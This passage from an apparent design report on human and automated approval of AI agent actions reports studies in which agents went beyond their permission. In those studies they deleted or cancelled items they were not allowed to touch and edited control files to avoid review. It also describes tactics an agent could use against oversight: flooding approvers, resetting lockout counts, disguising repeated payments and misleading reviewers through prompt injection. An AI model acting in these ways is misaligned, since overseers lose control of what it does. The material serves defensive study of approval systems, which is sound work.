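Habits can also carry over from one kind of request to another. Böhme and Köpsell tested this in *Trained to accept?* (2010) by showing each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of 12 versions of a consent dialog. People accepted more readily when the dialog looked more like a software licence agreement. Polite wording and buttons that presented the choice as voluntary made them less likely to consent. An approval card should therefore look different from the dialogs that people routinely click through, and should make clear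 that the overseer is free to refuse.

Cookie banners have since given people much more practice in agreeing to requests. *Evaluating browser based cookie settings*, a report by BIT, a British organisation that studies behaviour, found that a majority of participants accepted all cookies on a neutral banner, even though they differed in how comfortable they were with sharing data.

The design of the buttons matters too. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) describes field experiments with 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site, in which highlighting and preselecting options strongly affected people's choices. On more than 400 websites that share a consent service, about 21% of visitors refused cookies when the banner had a "Reject all" button, compared with only 1–4% when refusing took more than one click. In a 2024 experiment with 3,947 people in France, the banners people had already seen still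 influenced how they answered neutral ones afterwards.

Accepting a cookie rarely causes harm that the user notices, so these rates don't predict how people will treat a dangerous command. They are still a good reason to make refusing as easy as approving. The chance that work may stall can already discourage people from refusing an agent's request, and a hidden or smaller "no" button would discourage them further.

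### Changing how a request looks

Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance, Brock Kirwan and their colleagues measured habituation to security warnings by scanning people's brains and tracking their eyes over a five-day working week. Attention fell as the warnings repeated and recovered only partly between days, but it fell less when the warnings changed their appearance. The researchers then ran a three-week field experiment with people installing phone apps. Those who saw the same style of permission warning each time heeded it less and less, while the decline was much smaller for people whose warnings varied.

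Randomly changing the colour or layout of an approval card gives someone who has decided that the requests are harmless no new reason to read it. If genuine cards look different every time, people may also find an imitation less surprising. It is better to vary the card according to the action, so that a different appearance reflects an important difference in the request. For example, the card could show "new account number" at the top when a supplier's details have changed.

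Another approach is to make people interact with the important detail before they can continue. In one experiment, researchers got participants used to a dialog and then put critical information in one of its fields. Participants who had to interact with that field first were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision.

### Repeated login prompts

The closest precedent for deliberately flooding an overseer with requests is an attack on login systems. Many firms protect accounts with a phone app that asks the user to approve each login. Someone who has stolen a password can trigger these requests repeatedly until the user gives in. In September 2022, an attacker did this to an Uber contractor, who refused at first but eventually accepted a request, which let the attacker in.

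Microsoft has reported that about 1% of users accept an unexpected request the first time. If every later request carried the same risk, an attacker who sent each user 50 requests would get into about 40% of accounts. Real users vary more, since some will report the attack after the second request and others will tap "yes" to stop the requests.

Number matching makes this attack much harder. The login screen shows a number that the user must type into the phone app. Someone who didn't start the login can't see the number, so they can't approve the request by reflex. Microsoft made number matching compulsory for its own app's push notifications in May 2023. An attacker can still contact the user and talk them into typing the number. There is little public data on how much number matching has reduced successful attacks, so the argument for it is based mostly on how it works.

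Kodathala and colleagues compare an agent's flood of requests to these login attacks, but number matching would be less effective against an agent. An unexpected login request is suspicious in itself, whereas someone who has given an agent a job expects it to make requests. If the card displayed a number to copy, the approver could type it just as easily for a harmful action as for a harmless one.

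A better check would ask the approver for a detail that matches only if the action is right. For the first payment to the oven supplier, the card could hide the last four digits of the account number and ask the owner to enter them from the supplier's own paperwork. If the agent had substituted another account, the digits wouldn't match and the program would refuse the payment. This takes effort, so it suits only a few important requests, and it would need testing with real users.

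### Deciding which actions need a person

Asking is worthwhile when the loss it is likely to prevent is greater than the cost of the approver's attention:

*p* × *c* × *L* > *a*

Here *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *c* is the chance that the approver catches a harmful action, *L* is the irreversible loss, and *a* is the effort of reading the request.

Suppose the owner's time is worth £30 an hour, so 33 seconds cost about 28p. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the owner catches 60% of harmful requests, asking pays for itself when the possible loss is above about £460. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the threshold is about £2,000. Both thresholds are too low in one respect, because the formula omits the attention that each request takes from later ones.

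*L* includes only the loss that nobody can undo, and the size of that loss depends on the stakes. A product can therefore safely reduce the number of requests by making more actions reversible. It can keep earlier versions of files, move deleted records to a recycle bin, or hold outgoing emails for ten minutes.

*p* depends partly on whether the account is new. If one in 50 first payments to a new account were harmful, asking for approval would be worthwhile when the potential loss was more than about £23. But an agent can make an account look familiar by first sending it a payment too small to need approval. The program should therefore treat an account as known only after a person has approved it.

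*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes the approval rules of the scientific platform mentioned earlier. The agent must ask before it writes outside the user's project, because a file elsewhere in the home directory could change the agent's own permissions. It can read logs and documentation without asking. These rules depend on where an action takes effect, so the agent can't avoid asking by describing its action as routine.

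Letting an agent read files freely is safe only if the program controls how data can leave. Reading the bakery's payroll does no harm in itself, but once the agent emails it to a stranger, nobody can take the data back.

### The cost of a list of trusted tools

Rules are harder to write for shell commands, because the same program can do harmless and harmful things. Weng's prototype lets trusted tools run without an approval request unless it finds something dangerous in the command. The 133 abuses mentioned earlier, 10.0% of the 1,330 tested, passed without one for this reason.

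Weng then ran the prototype on 28,798 examples of ordinary commands from a public guide to 6,503 tools. The prototype marked 87.0% of the commands uninspectable, mostly because the tool wasn't on the trusted list. It flagged others for a specific danger, so in total it would have asked for approval of 95.9%. A longer trusted list would reduce these requests but let more abuses through.

Neither figure reflects a normal working day. The guide covers both obscure and common tools, while a developer's agent probably uses a few dozen tools most of the time, so trusting those would remove far more requests than the 87.0% suggests. The 133 silent passes also vary in seriousness. Of these, 85 wrote to temporary folders and eight did harmless basic tasks such as creating a folder. Another 19 wrote files that could do damage only if a later command used them. The remaining 21 included misuse of text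 editors and similar programs that the prototype failed to recognise.

Better analysis can ease the trade-off. Weng reduced the silent passes from 15.0% to 10.0%, largely by making the prototype detect commands that write outside the project and check more places for password files. Running unfamiliar commands in an isolated copy of the project would also help, because a mistake there has little effect until the agent tries to move the result out. The product can then request approval once for the result instead of many times for the commands.

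Kodathala and colleagues simulated the same trade-off with an approver who became more likely to approve after each request in a ten-task session. Attacks succeeded 35% of the time when the program asked for approval of every action and 62% when it never asked. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, they succeeded 31% of the time, but 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions that no longer needed approval. The approver made far fewer mistakes, but the gaps in the rules cancelled out most of the benefit. The best policy also changed with the researchers' assumptions about fatigue, so the simulation can't establish how many requests are too many.

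### A daily request budget

A firm can start with how much time its approvers have. At 33 seconds each, 200 requests take 1 hour and 50 minutes, while ten take five and a half minutes. With only ten, the owner could spend three minutes on each, enough time to phone a supplier or open an invoice, and still finish in half an hour.

Suppose the bakery's agent takes 200 actions in a day. The owner could reach a budget of ten requests as follows:

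| Actions | Number | What the program does | Approval cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices, emails and bank records | 130 | Allows and logs them | 0 |
| Editing spreadsheets and drafts with saved versions | 48 | Allows and logs them | 0 |
| Paying three regular suppliers | 12 | Asks once per supplier, then applies a capped standing grant | 3 |
| Paying new accounts | 2 | Asks each time | 2 |
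| Emailing new outside contacts | 5 | Asks each time | 5 |
| Permanently deleting records | 3 | Refuses | 0 |

The last row matters because some actions shouldn't reach the owner at all. If the agent never needs to delete records permanently, an approval card asking the owner to allow it only gives them a chance to make a mistake. Some firms will also send part of the list to an automated reviewer.

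If the agent uses up its daily budget of ten requests by noon, the program should hold further requests until the owner has time for them, and never approve them automatically. Otherwise, an agent could use up the budget with harmless requests and then act without approval. If the agent regularly exceeds the budget, that is a sign that the rules need changing, or that the agent has more work than it should do without closer supervision.

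### Caps, duplicates and lockouts

A budget limits ordinary requests, but an agent trying to wear someone down can use its whole allowance in a minute. To prevent such flooding, Kodathala and colleagues' ASU program shows only one pending card per session and allows three pending requests per user across all sessions. It also accepts at most six calls a minute from each session, combines identical retries into one card, and locks the agent out after three refusals.

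Few products limit the number of pending requests by default. The researchers could measure how seven of the agent frameworks and tools in their audit responded to flooding, and none of the seven had a limit. In five of them, a single turn by the model produced 20 requests at once. Microsoft's approval design, which did well in other tests, accepted 50 requests and left any limit to the surrounding software.

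Merging duplicates mainly helps with an honest agent that retries after a delay. An agent resubmitting a refused request can change £640 to £641 so that it no longer counts as a duplicate. The program should therefore group requests by tool and recipient, and show the owner a line such as "fourth request to pay this account today". The owner must still approve each exact payment separately.

These limits reduced the success of flooding but didn't stop it. In the simulations, an agent that flooded an approver whose attention was imperfect always succeeded without limits, and succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with them. The 60% figure is for ASU's default settings and comes from only 20 trials, so the true rate for that simulated approver could be from 39% to 78%.

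The earlier calculation for several harmful requests in a row also shows why lockouts leave so much risk. If the catch rate is *c* and the lockout comes after *k* refusals, the chance that at least one harmful request passes is 1 − *c*ᵏ, again assuming independent decisions.

| Catch rate | Lockout after one refusal | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 64% | 78% |
| 80% | 20% | 36% | 49% |
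| 95% | 5% | 10% | 14% |

Locking the agent out after one refusal is much safer, but it would also stop an honest agent whenever the user wanted something done differently. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of requests. At 200 requests a day, that is about six refusals, enough to trigger a three-refusal lockout twice a day. At ten requests a day, the same lockout would trigger about once every ten days. Strict lockouts are therefore practical only when the agent rarely makes requests.

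If the program counts only consecutive refusals, an agent could reset the count by inserting a harmless request that the user is sure to approve. The program could instead lock the agent out after one refused payment to a new account and allow more refusals for small edits. The lock must apply across sessions, so that the agent can't escape it by starting a new one. Before lifting the lock, someone should review the refused requests together, since a pattern may be obvious even if each request looked reasonable on its own.

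### Friction and users who switch prompts off

Designers sometimes add friction, such as an extra click, a delay or a phrase to type, to make people think before they approve. Extra clicks seem to do little. Akhawe and Felt found that Chrome users ignored malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox users, although ignoring a warning took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox. About 85% of the people who reached Firefox's final certificate dialog confirmed their choice. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and that further clicks rarely change their minds.

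This fits the cookie results, where an extra click did discourage people from refusing. Most visitors want to reach the website, so they will click through an obstacle but won't look for a way to refuse cookies. An approver who wants the agent to finish will probably behave similarly.

Typed confirmation is more promising if the required text depends on the action. People can learn to type "yes" or "confirm" as automatically as they click a button, but to type the amount of a payment, they have to look at it. Typing it still doesn't make them question whether the amount is right.

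A delay gives people time to read a request but can't make them read it, and the total time added grows with the number of requests. A five-second delay adds almost 17 minutes to the day for 200 requests, compared with 50 seconds for ten. Adding friction to every request also means people can't use it to tell which ones are more serious.

The most serious side effect is that people switch approval requests off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It adds that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send data just as a shell command can, so the second kind of rule is less restrictive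 than it looks.

If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, as the total suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule let the agent do nearly anything. Anthropic's wording could also mean that they are shares of the users who wrote rules, which would be less alarming. Either way, 62% of users had at some point turned off all permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

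These figures don't show why people made these choices. Some may have been working in an isolated environment where a mistake could do little harm. But the payroll company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, reportedly adopted an automated reviewer because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

A product can make users less likely to grant broad permissions or turn off approval requests by offering a narrower option when they tire of being asked. If a developer's agent keeps running the same tests, the approval request could offer to allow that test command in that project until the end of the day, instead of offering to "always allow Python". If the developer still wants to turn off all requests, the program can keep asking about a few actions, such as sending data outside the firm, and turn the other requests back on in the next session.

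A firm should also count sessions without requests when it measures how well approvals protect it. If people catch 60% of harmful requests, but a quarter of sessions have no requests and harmful actions are as common in those sessions as in the rest, people will catch only 45% of harmful actions overall.

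## Using automated reviewers before or instead of people

An automated reviewer can reduce the number of requests that reach people by answering most of them itself. It can screen requests before a person sees them or replace the person for most of the work. Claude Code's auto mode mainly replaces the person, and Anthropic has published more about it than most companies have about their equivalents. According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive sessions in recent versions start in auto mode by default on every plan.

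### How auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code's auto mode applies fixed rules before it consults a model. It checks the user's rules, then lets the agent read files and edit most files in its working folder without review. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the reviewer, a second model that Anthropic calls the classifier. Auto mode also suspends very broad standing permissions, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

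The reviewer has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, the second stage looks at the same information again and reasons before deciding. In March 2026, Anthropic published results for both stages:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 tool calls from Anthropic's staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
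| Harmful actions allowed (52 from real sessions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data allowed (1,000 invented cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage lets almost all harmless work continue, but it also lets more harmful actions through. In the 52 real cases, the agent went further than the user wanted while trying to help. With so few cases, the true miss rate for such actions could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

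### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups. Claude Code removes the agent's messages and tool results. Anthropic hides the messages so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user approved the action earlier. Hiding tool results keeps instructions planted in a file or web page away from the reviewer, so text that compromises the agent can't directly compromise the reviewer too.

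In Anthropic's other tests, giving the reviewer the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching agents that had gone too far. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

Hiding tool results can also hide a fact the reviewer needs. If a user says "cancel my old job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whose job that is. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran one checking procedure on nine models with and without tool results. Even when the user's request stated which jobs the agent could cancel, the models allowed 60% of the wrong cancellations without tool results and 4% with them.

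A trusted program can avoid much of this trade-off by looking up the necessary facts itself. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks what would be lost and tells the reviewer. It also checks whether the destination of an upload is public or private. The reviewer gets these facts without seeing everything else the agent has read.

### What auto mode blocks and when a person takes over

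Auto mode's default rules cover actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on untrusted code or credentials, or affect other people's work. Some protect the approval process. According to Anthropic's documentation, the reviewer blocks an agent from approving its own code change, merging a change that no person has approved, or sending keystrokes to the Claude Code window to operate its controls.

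Users can lift many of these blocks by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For instance, telling the agent it may overwrite history isn't enough unless the user also names the branch. Such an approval normally covers one action. Anthropic treats sending code or secrets to an outside destination more strictly, and the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

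A user can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push". The reviewer rereads the conversation each time, so it can lose a limit when Claude Code shortens a long session. A rule in the settings that forbids the action isn't lost this way.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. If the reviewer doesn't return a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

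### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar feature called Auto-review. Codex runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network, and only actions that need to go beyond those limits reach the reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and blocked seven. The agent found a safer route after four of those blocks and stopped to ask a person after the other three.

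A person therefore answered three requests instead of 720. The sandbox had already removed most possible requests, but the reviewer never checks what happens inside it.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a reviewer that reads more than Claude Code's does:

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's messages to the user | Hidden | Shown |
| Agent's private reasoning | Hidden | Hidden |
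| Tool results | Hidden, apart from certain facts Claude Code looks up | Shown where relevant |
| Limit on blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| What happens at the limit | A person answers requests | Codex interrupts the agent's work |

Codex's reviewer can also run its own read-only checks. These checks help it identify what an action would affect, but they also expose it to text written by the agent or planted by an outsider. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

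On invented test cases, Auto-review caught 90.3% of actions by overeager agents and 99.3% of prompt injection attacks in three categories. The prompt injection figure falls to 90.2% when deletions and data tampering are included, although the researchers consider many of those misses too minor to block. They also warn against relying on Auto-review to stop a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

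### What a person adds to an automated reviewer

In the study where paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode. Its published totals are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

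The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, or about 5%. Adding a similarly inattentive person after the reviewer would therefore have raised the overall catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

If people had been as likely to catch these commands as the others, they would have caught about 16. The shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps the commands that got past the reviewer also looked less dangerous to people. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, so a few especially misleading ones could account for many of the 110 that both the reviewer and people missed.

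In everyday use, a person who checks the actions the reviewer allows would also see harmful requests much less often. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and the reviewer blocks 89% of harmful actions and 0.4% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it would allow about 99,500, of which 11 would be harmful. Someone checking all of them would see a harmful one about once in every 9,000 requests, and would have little reason to keep reading carefully.

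If an attentive person caught 60% of what the automated reviewer missed, as Yan's participants did with harmful requests in general, the overall catch rate would reach almost 96%. But people are unlikely to stay that attentive over thousands of harmless requests.

Asking people only about blocked actions creates a different risk, that they will approve harmful ones. Under the same assumptions, nearly one in five blocked actions would be harmful, so each request would be far more worth reading. But the testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the reviewer blocked. If people with the same habits could overrule every block, the catch rate would fall to 13%. The testers didn't know that a reviewer had objected, and a warning would probably have made them more careful. The approval card for a blocked action should therefore state the reviewer's reason and require more than a quick click.

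People are more useful when they review a short list of serious actions, including those the automated reviewer would allow. Claude Code supports this through "ask" rules, which require a person's approval even in auto mode. These rules match the command as written, so a different command with the same effect may not trigger them. A rule based on the effect, such as any payment to a new account, is safer.

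Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use both fixed rules and manual review. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how these engineers forbid the most dangerous commands in their settings, and how one of them goes back to manual approval for work that affects other teams.

### Tests with attacks and real sessions

For a two-week pilot, Apollo Research inserted invented attacks into records of real coding work. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, and Anthropic then gave the automated reviewer more information about the files and destinations involved. Apollo tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

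Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These include the attacks Anthropic had used to improve the reviewer, so the rate for new attacks may be higher. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so neither figure measures how often the reviewer fails in ordinary work.

In the Trajectory Labs comparison described earlier, no attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded without the automated reviewer, assuming 720 attempts against each of the three models. The comparison is therefore more informative about Codex, where Auto-review reduced successful attacks by more than two-thirds. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which might do better.

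Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This is weaker evidence than it appears, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The safety system may also have flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, which would lower the share of flagged sessions with serious harm even if auto mode prevented nothing.

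### When the user has not stated the limits

Independent researchers got much worse results when the agent's instructions were vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code in auto mode on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting old files. Each request left some doubt about which items the agent could touch. The agent attempted 142 actions that exceeded its permission, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81.0%).

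Of those 115 actions, 51 never reached the reviewer. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored items. Auto mode lets an agent edit files in its project without review because version control can usually restore them, but that may not be enough protection when a file controls a live system. A product should therefore base such exemptions on what a file controls as well as where it is stored.

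The reviewer also did badly on the actions it saw, allowing 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocking 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues caution against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, because their test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together.

Yang and colleagues repeated the tasks in late 2026 with newer versions of three products. Claude Code's reviewer allowed 13 of 24 actions that went too far, Codex's allowed 78 of 84, and the one in Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, allowed 28 of 35. No product's reviewer was significantly more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one.

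But 132 of these 143 actions broke rules that weren't in the user's request or the tool results. In one case, for example, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The reviewers couldn't have known the exact limits, so the results partly reflect vague requests. They still fall short of Anthropic's own policy of treating anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

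The researchers then added a sentence stating the limits and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| Product | Forbidden actions allowed, before → after | Permitted actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Stating the limits led the reviewer to allow fewer forbidden actions and block fewer permitted ones. A more powerful reviewer didn't reliably reduce either error. With Claude Opus 5.5 as its reviewer, Claude Code allowed just one of the 24 forbidden actions, but only because the model refused to give a verdict in the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. Claude Code also blocked far more permitted actions with this reviewer.

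Some of the remaining misses show that a reviewer can identify the limits and still not enforce them. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and allowed 16 of them. In nearly all of these cases, its explanation mentioned that the action was small or reversible. A firm's policy should state whether low risk can excuse an action the user didn't authorise.

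Stating the limits helped the agents even more. When the researchers ran all the tasks again with the added sentences, none of the agents attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs. The researchers had a complete list of limits because they took them from the answer key, whereas real users will forget some. Even so, the bakery's owner can easily write "pay only suppliers on our list, and nothing above £1,000". A person may have to approve anything outside those limits, but the limits will be clear to both the agent and the reviewer.

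*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) also tested reviewers against a written policy. It reports that the model Qwen3.5-27B judged 99.1% of 1,215 requests correctly, with one wrong approval and ten wrong refusals. In a separate test, a filter designed to detect harmful content allowed 72 of 80 forbidden requests. Such a filter is a poor substitute for an automated reviewer because a request for a forbidden payment may contain no offensive or dangerous text.

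### Language models as approvers

The information on the approval card matters for automated reviewers too. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 language models from nine companies 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that resembled them. The models saw either the agent's description or the trusted card. On average, they caught 30% of the harmful requests with the description and 98% with the card. For the weakest model, the rates were 13% and 90%.

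In several kinds of attack, the description contained no sign of harm, so careless reading doesn't explain why the models missed them. Without the card, the models caught 96% of attacks that used a lookalike web address when the agent repeated the address in its description. With the card, they did worst when the agent had substituted a plausible-looking value, catching 88% of those requests.

The models refused none of the harmless requests with the description, but refused 16% of them with the card. Most of these refusals resulted from the test material, in which the researchers had replaced the text of messages and files with placeholders such as "report placeholder". The models gave this as the reason for 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those 88 the false refusal rate would have been 2%. The placeholders don't explain the high catch rate, which would still be 0.92 if a harmful request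 counted as missed whenever the model mentioned a placeholder in refusing it.

These results come from single requests with the user's task clearly stated, which are favourable conditions. They also show that a model replacing a human reviewer still needs a trusted renderer.

### The dispute over relying on a reviewer

The strongest argument for automated reviewers is that they don't get tired. Auto mode's block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted, while the testers' catch rate fell. If the reviewer had an independent 89% chance of catching each of three harmful requests, at least one would get through about 30% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the testers.

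A consistent automated reviewer can also repeat the same mistake, so someone who finds an action it misses may be able to keep using it. Attackers can also test attempts on their own copy of a product before using them on anyone else, which they can't do with a particular person's judgment. The 30% figure therefore describes ordinary mistakes better than deliberate attacks.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He is more concerned about prompt injection. An agent might follow a software package's ordinary-looking setup instructions and run malicious code, and he doubts that any reviewer could reliably prevent this. He wants more independent tests and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

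Less than three weeks later, an outside researcher reported attacks on auto mode that worked in three or four out of five attempts. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* contrasts this with the Trajectory Labs test, in which no attacks succeeded. The samples are too small to give a reliable success rate, but they show that attacks were possible despite the earlier result.

The two sides disagree less about what users should do. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and OpenAI describes Auto-review as an addition to a well-designed sandbox. The evidence supports replacing routine approval clicks with an automated reviewer, but not giving an agent access to more money or data because an automated reviewer checks its actions.

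### Who is accountable when nobody decided

When a person approves a harmful payment, the firm can ask that person why. If an automated reviewer approved it, the reviewer can't usefully be held responsible, and responsibility could lie with the user who set the task, the manager who allowed automated review, or the company that built the reviewer.

It matters whether users chose the automated reviewer or got it by default. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, says that when he switched auto mode on himself, he accepted responsibility for any mistakes. He points out that a default also applies to people who never thought about it. A company that makes automated review the default takes on more responsibility for explaining the review's limits. Anthropic makes an exception for organisations that use its settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Their sessions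 start with manual approval unless someone chooses otherwise.

Another approach is to make one person responsible for the finished work. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes a team that tries to minimise human review time without causing more faults. One of its principles is "You land it, you own it" (landing a change means adding it to the main version of the code). This works when somebody makes a deliberate decision after the agent has finished. With a payment, there may be no chance to do so, because the money is gone as soon as the agent acts.

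A firm can fairly hold an approver responsible only if it gave them accurate information and enough time, so keeping a person in the process only to have someone to blame doesn't solve the problem.

For each automated verdict, the log should therefore record the model and version, the policy in force, the information the reviewer received, and the person who authorised automated review for that kind of action, not just the word "approved". The bakery's owner could then answer for letting a reviewer handle regular supplier payments of up to £400. The program should still require the owner's signed approval for a first payment to a new account, because the owner may later have to explain that decision to a bank or an insurer.

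## Testing an approval process with planted requests

The bakery's owner can take responsibility for an approval process only if they know how often it stops a harmful action. Ordinary records don't contain this figure, because nobody knows which approved requests were harmful. A firm can estimate it by planting requests that look harmful but have no effect if approved, and counting how many the approvers refuse.

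### What to measure

An approver who refuses every request has a perfect catch rate, but also a false refusal rate of 100%. Someone who tosses a coin for each request catches half of the harmful ones and refuses half of the harmless ones and, like the first approver, does not tell the two apart.

Psychologists combine the two rates in a score called *d′* ("d-prime"):

*d′* = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*)

Here *c* is the catch rate, *f* is the false refusal rate, and *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A score of zero means the approver refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often.

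| Approver | Catch rate | False refusal rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | Undefined |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Wary | 90% | 30% | 1.81 |
| Careful | 80% | 5% | 2.49 |

The wary approver catches more harmful requests, but the careful one is better at telling them from harmless ones. Out of 200 harmless requests, the wary approver would refuse 60 and the careful one 10. A firm might still prefer the wary approver for first payments to new accounts, where a false refusal requires a phone call but a miss could cost thousands of pounds.

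Airports have the longest experience with this kind of test. Their X-ray machines insert stored images of weapons into pictures of passengers' bags and record whether the screener notices. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) found that some screeners almost never raised an alarm when there was no inserted image, while one did so 19% of the time. A screener can therefore have a high catch rate partly because they raise alarms readily.

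The firm should also plant harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, so that it can measure false refusals. Refusals of real requests are a poor substitute, because some of those requests might have been harmful.

The time per decision indicates how much work the protection adds for approvers. If a new card raises the catch rate by two percentage points but doubles the reading time, approvers may soon stop reading it.

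The remaining measure is comprehension. After a few randomly chosen decisions, the program can hide the card and ask who will receive the money, how much and how often, then compare the replies with the tool call. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, comprehension was 57.1% with the conventional prompt and 81.7% with the ledger. The replies help distinguish approvers who misread a card, which then needs to be clearer, from those who knowingly approved a harmful action and need a clearer policy. If someone gives a wrong reply about a real request, the program should show the card again before running anything.

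### How to plant a request safely

A planted request should test the whole approval process, not just the person at the end of it:

1. Someone who isn't an approver writes the requests, preferably by changing one detail of a real past request, and records the right answer to each.
2. A trusted program inserts a dummy tool call before the renderer builds the card. The test then also covers the renderer and the program that chooses the approver.
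3. The dummy call leads to no real tool, so nothing happens if the approver says yes. The list of planted requests stays where neither the agent nor the approver can read it.
4. The program chooses the position at random, early in some sessions and late in others, and records how many requests came before.
5. As soon as the approver answers or starts to check the request, the program reveals the test and points out the harmful detail. It then shows any real request that was waiting.

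Anthropic's study used a simpler method, replacing only the text of a prompt. This is enough to test human overseers, but it doesn't test the renderer. Overseers should give no weight to an agent's claim that a request is "only a test", since a compromised agent could say this to get a harmful action approved.

All three kinds of false request need to appear, and each needs its own definition of success.

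| Kind | Example at the bakery | What counts as catching it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | A payment for a delivery that never took place | The owner checks the delivery records and refuses |
| Misframed | "Flour invoice, £640" for a call that sets up a monthly payment | The owner sees "every month" on the card and refuses |
| Misrouted | A £6,000 payment that goes to the Saturday assistant | The assistant refuses or passes it to the owner |

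Revealing the test promptly prevents trouble elsewhere, since the owner might otherwise accuse the flour supplier of fraud over a planted invoice. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, took a similar precaution when they slipped test mammograms into a hospital's real screening work. They gave the cases fictitious names, and only told a radiologist that a case was a test if the radiologist tried to file a final report of an abnormality.

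Planted requests must also look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 X-ray images with threats inserted into them. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If approvers learn to recognise the tests, the catch rate will rise even though they are no better at spotting real spoofed requests. Whoever runs the tests can check for this by asking approvers, after revealing each one, whether they had guessed it was a test.

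### How many planted requests are enough

Suppose approvers catch 40 of 50 planted requests. The estimated catch rate is 80%, but luck could easily have changed the result. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a range of plausible true rates:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

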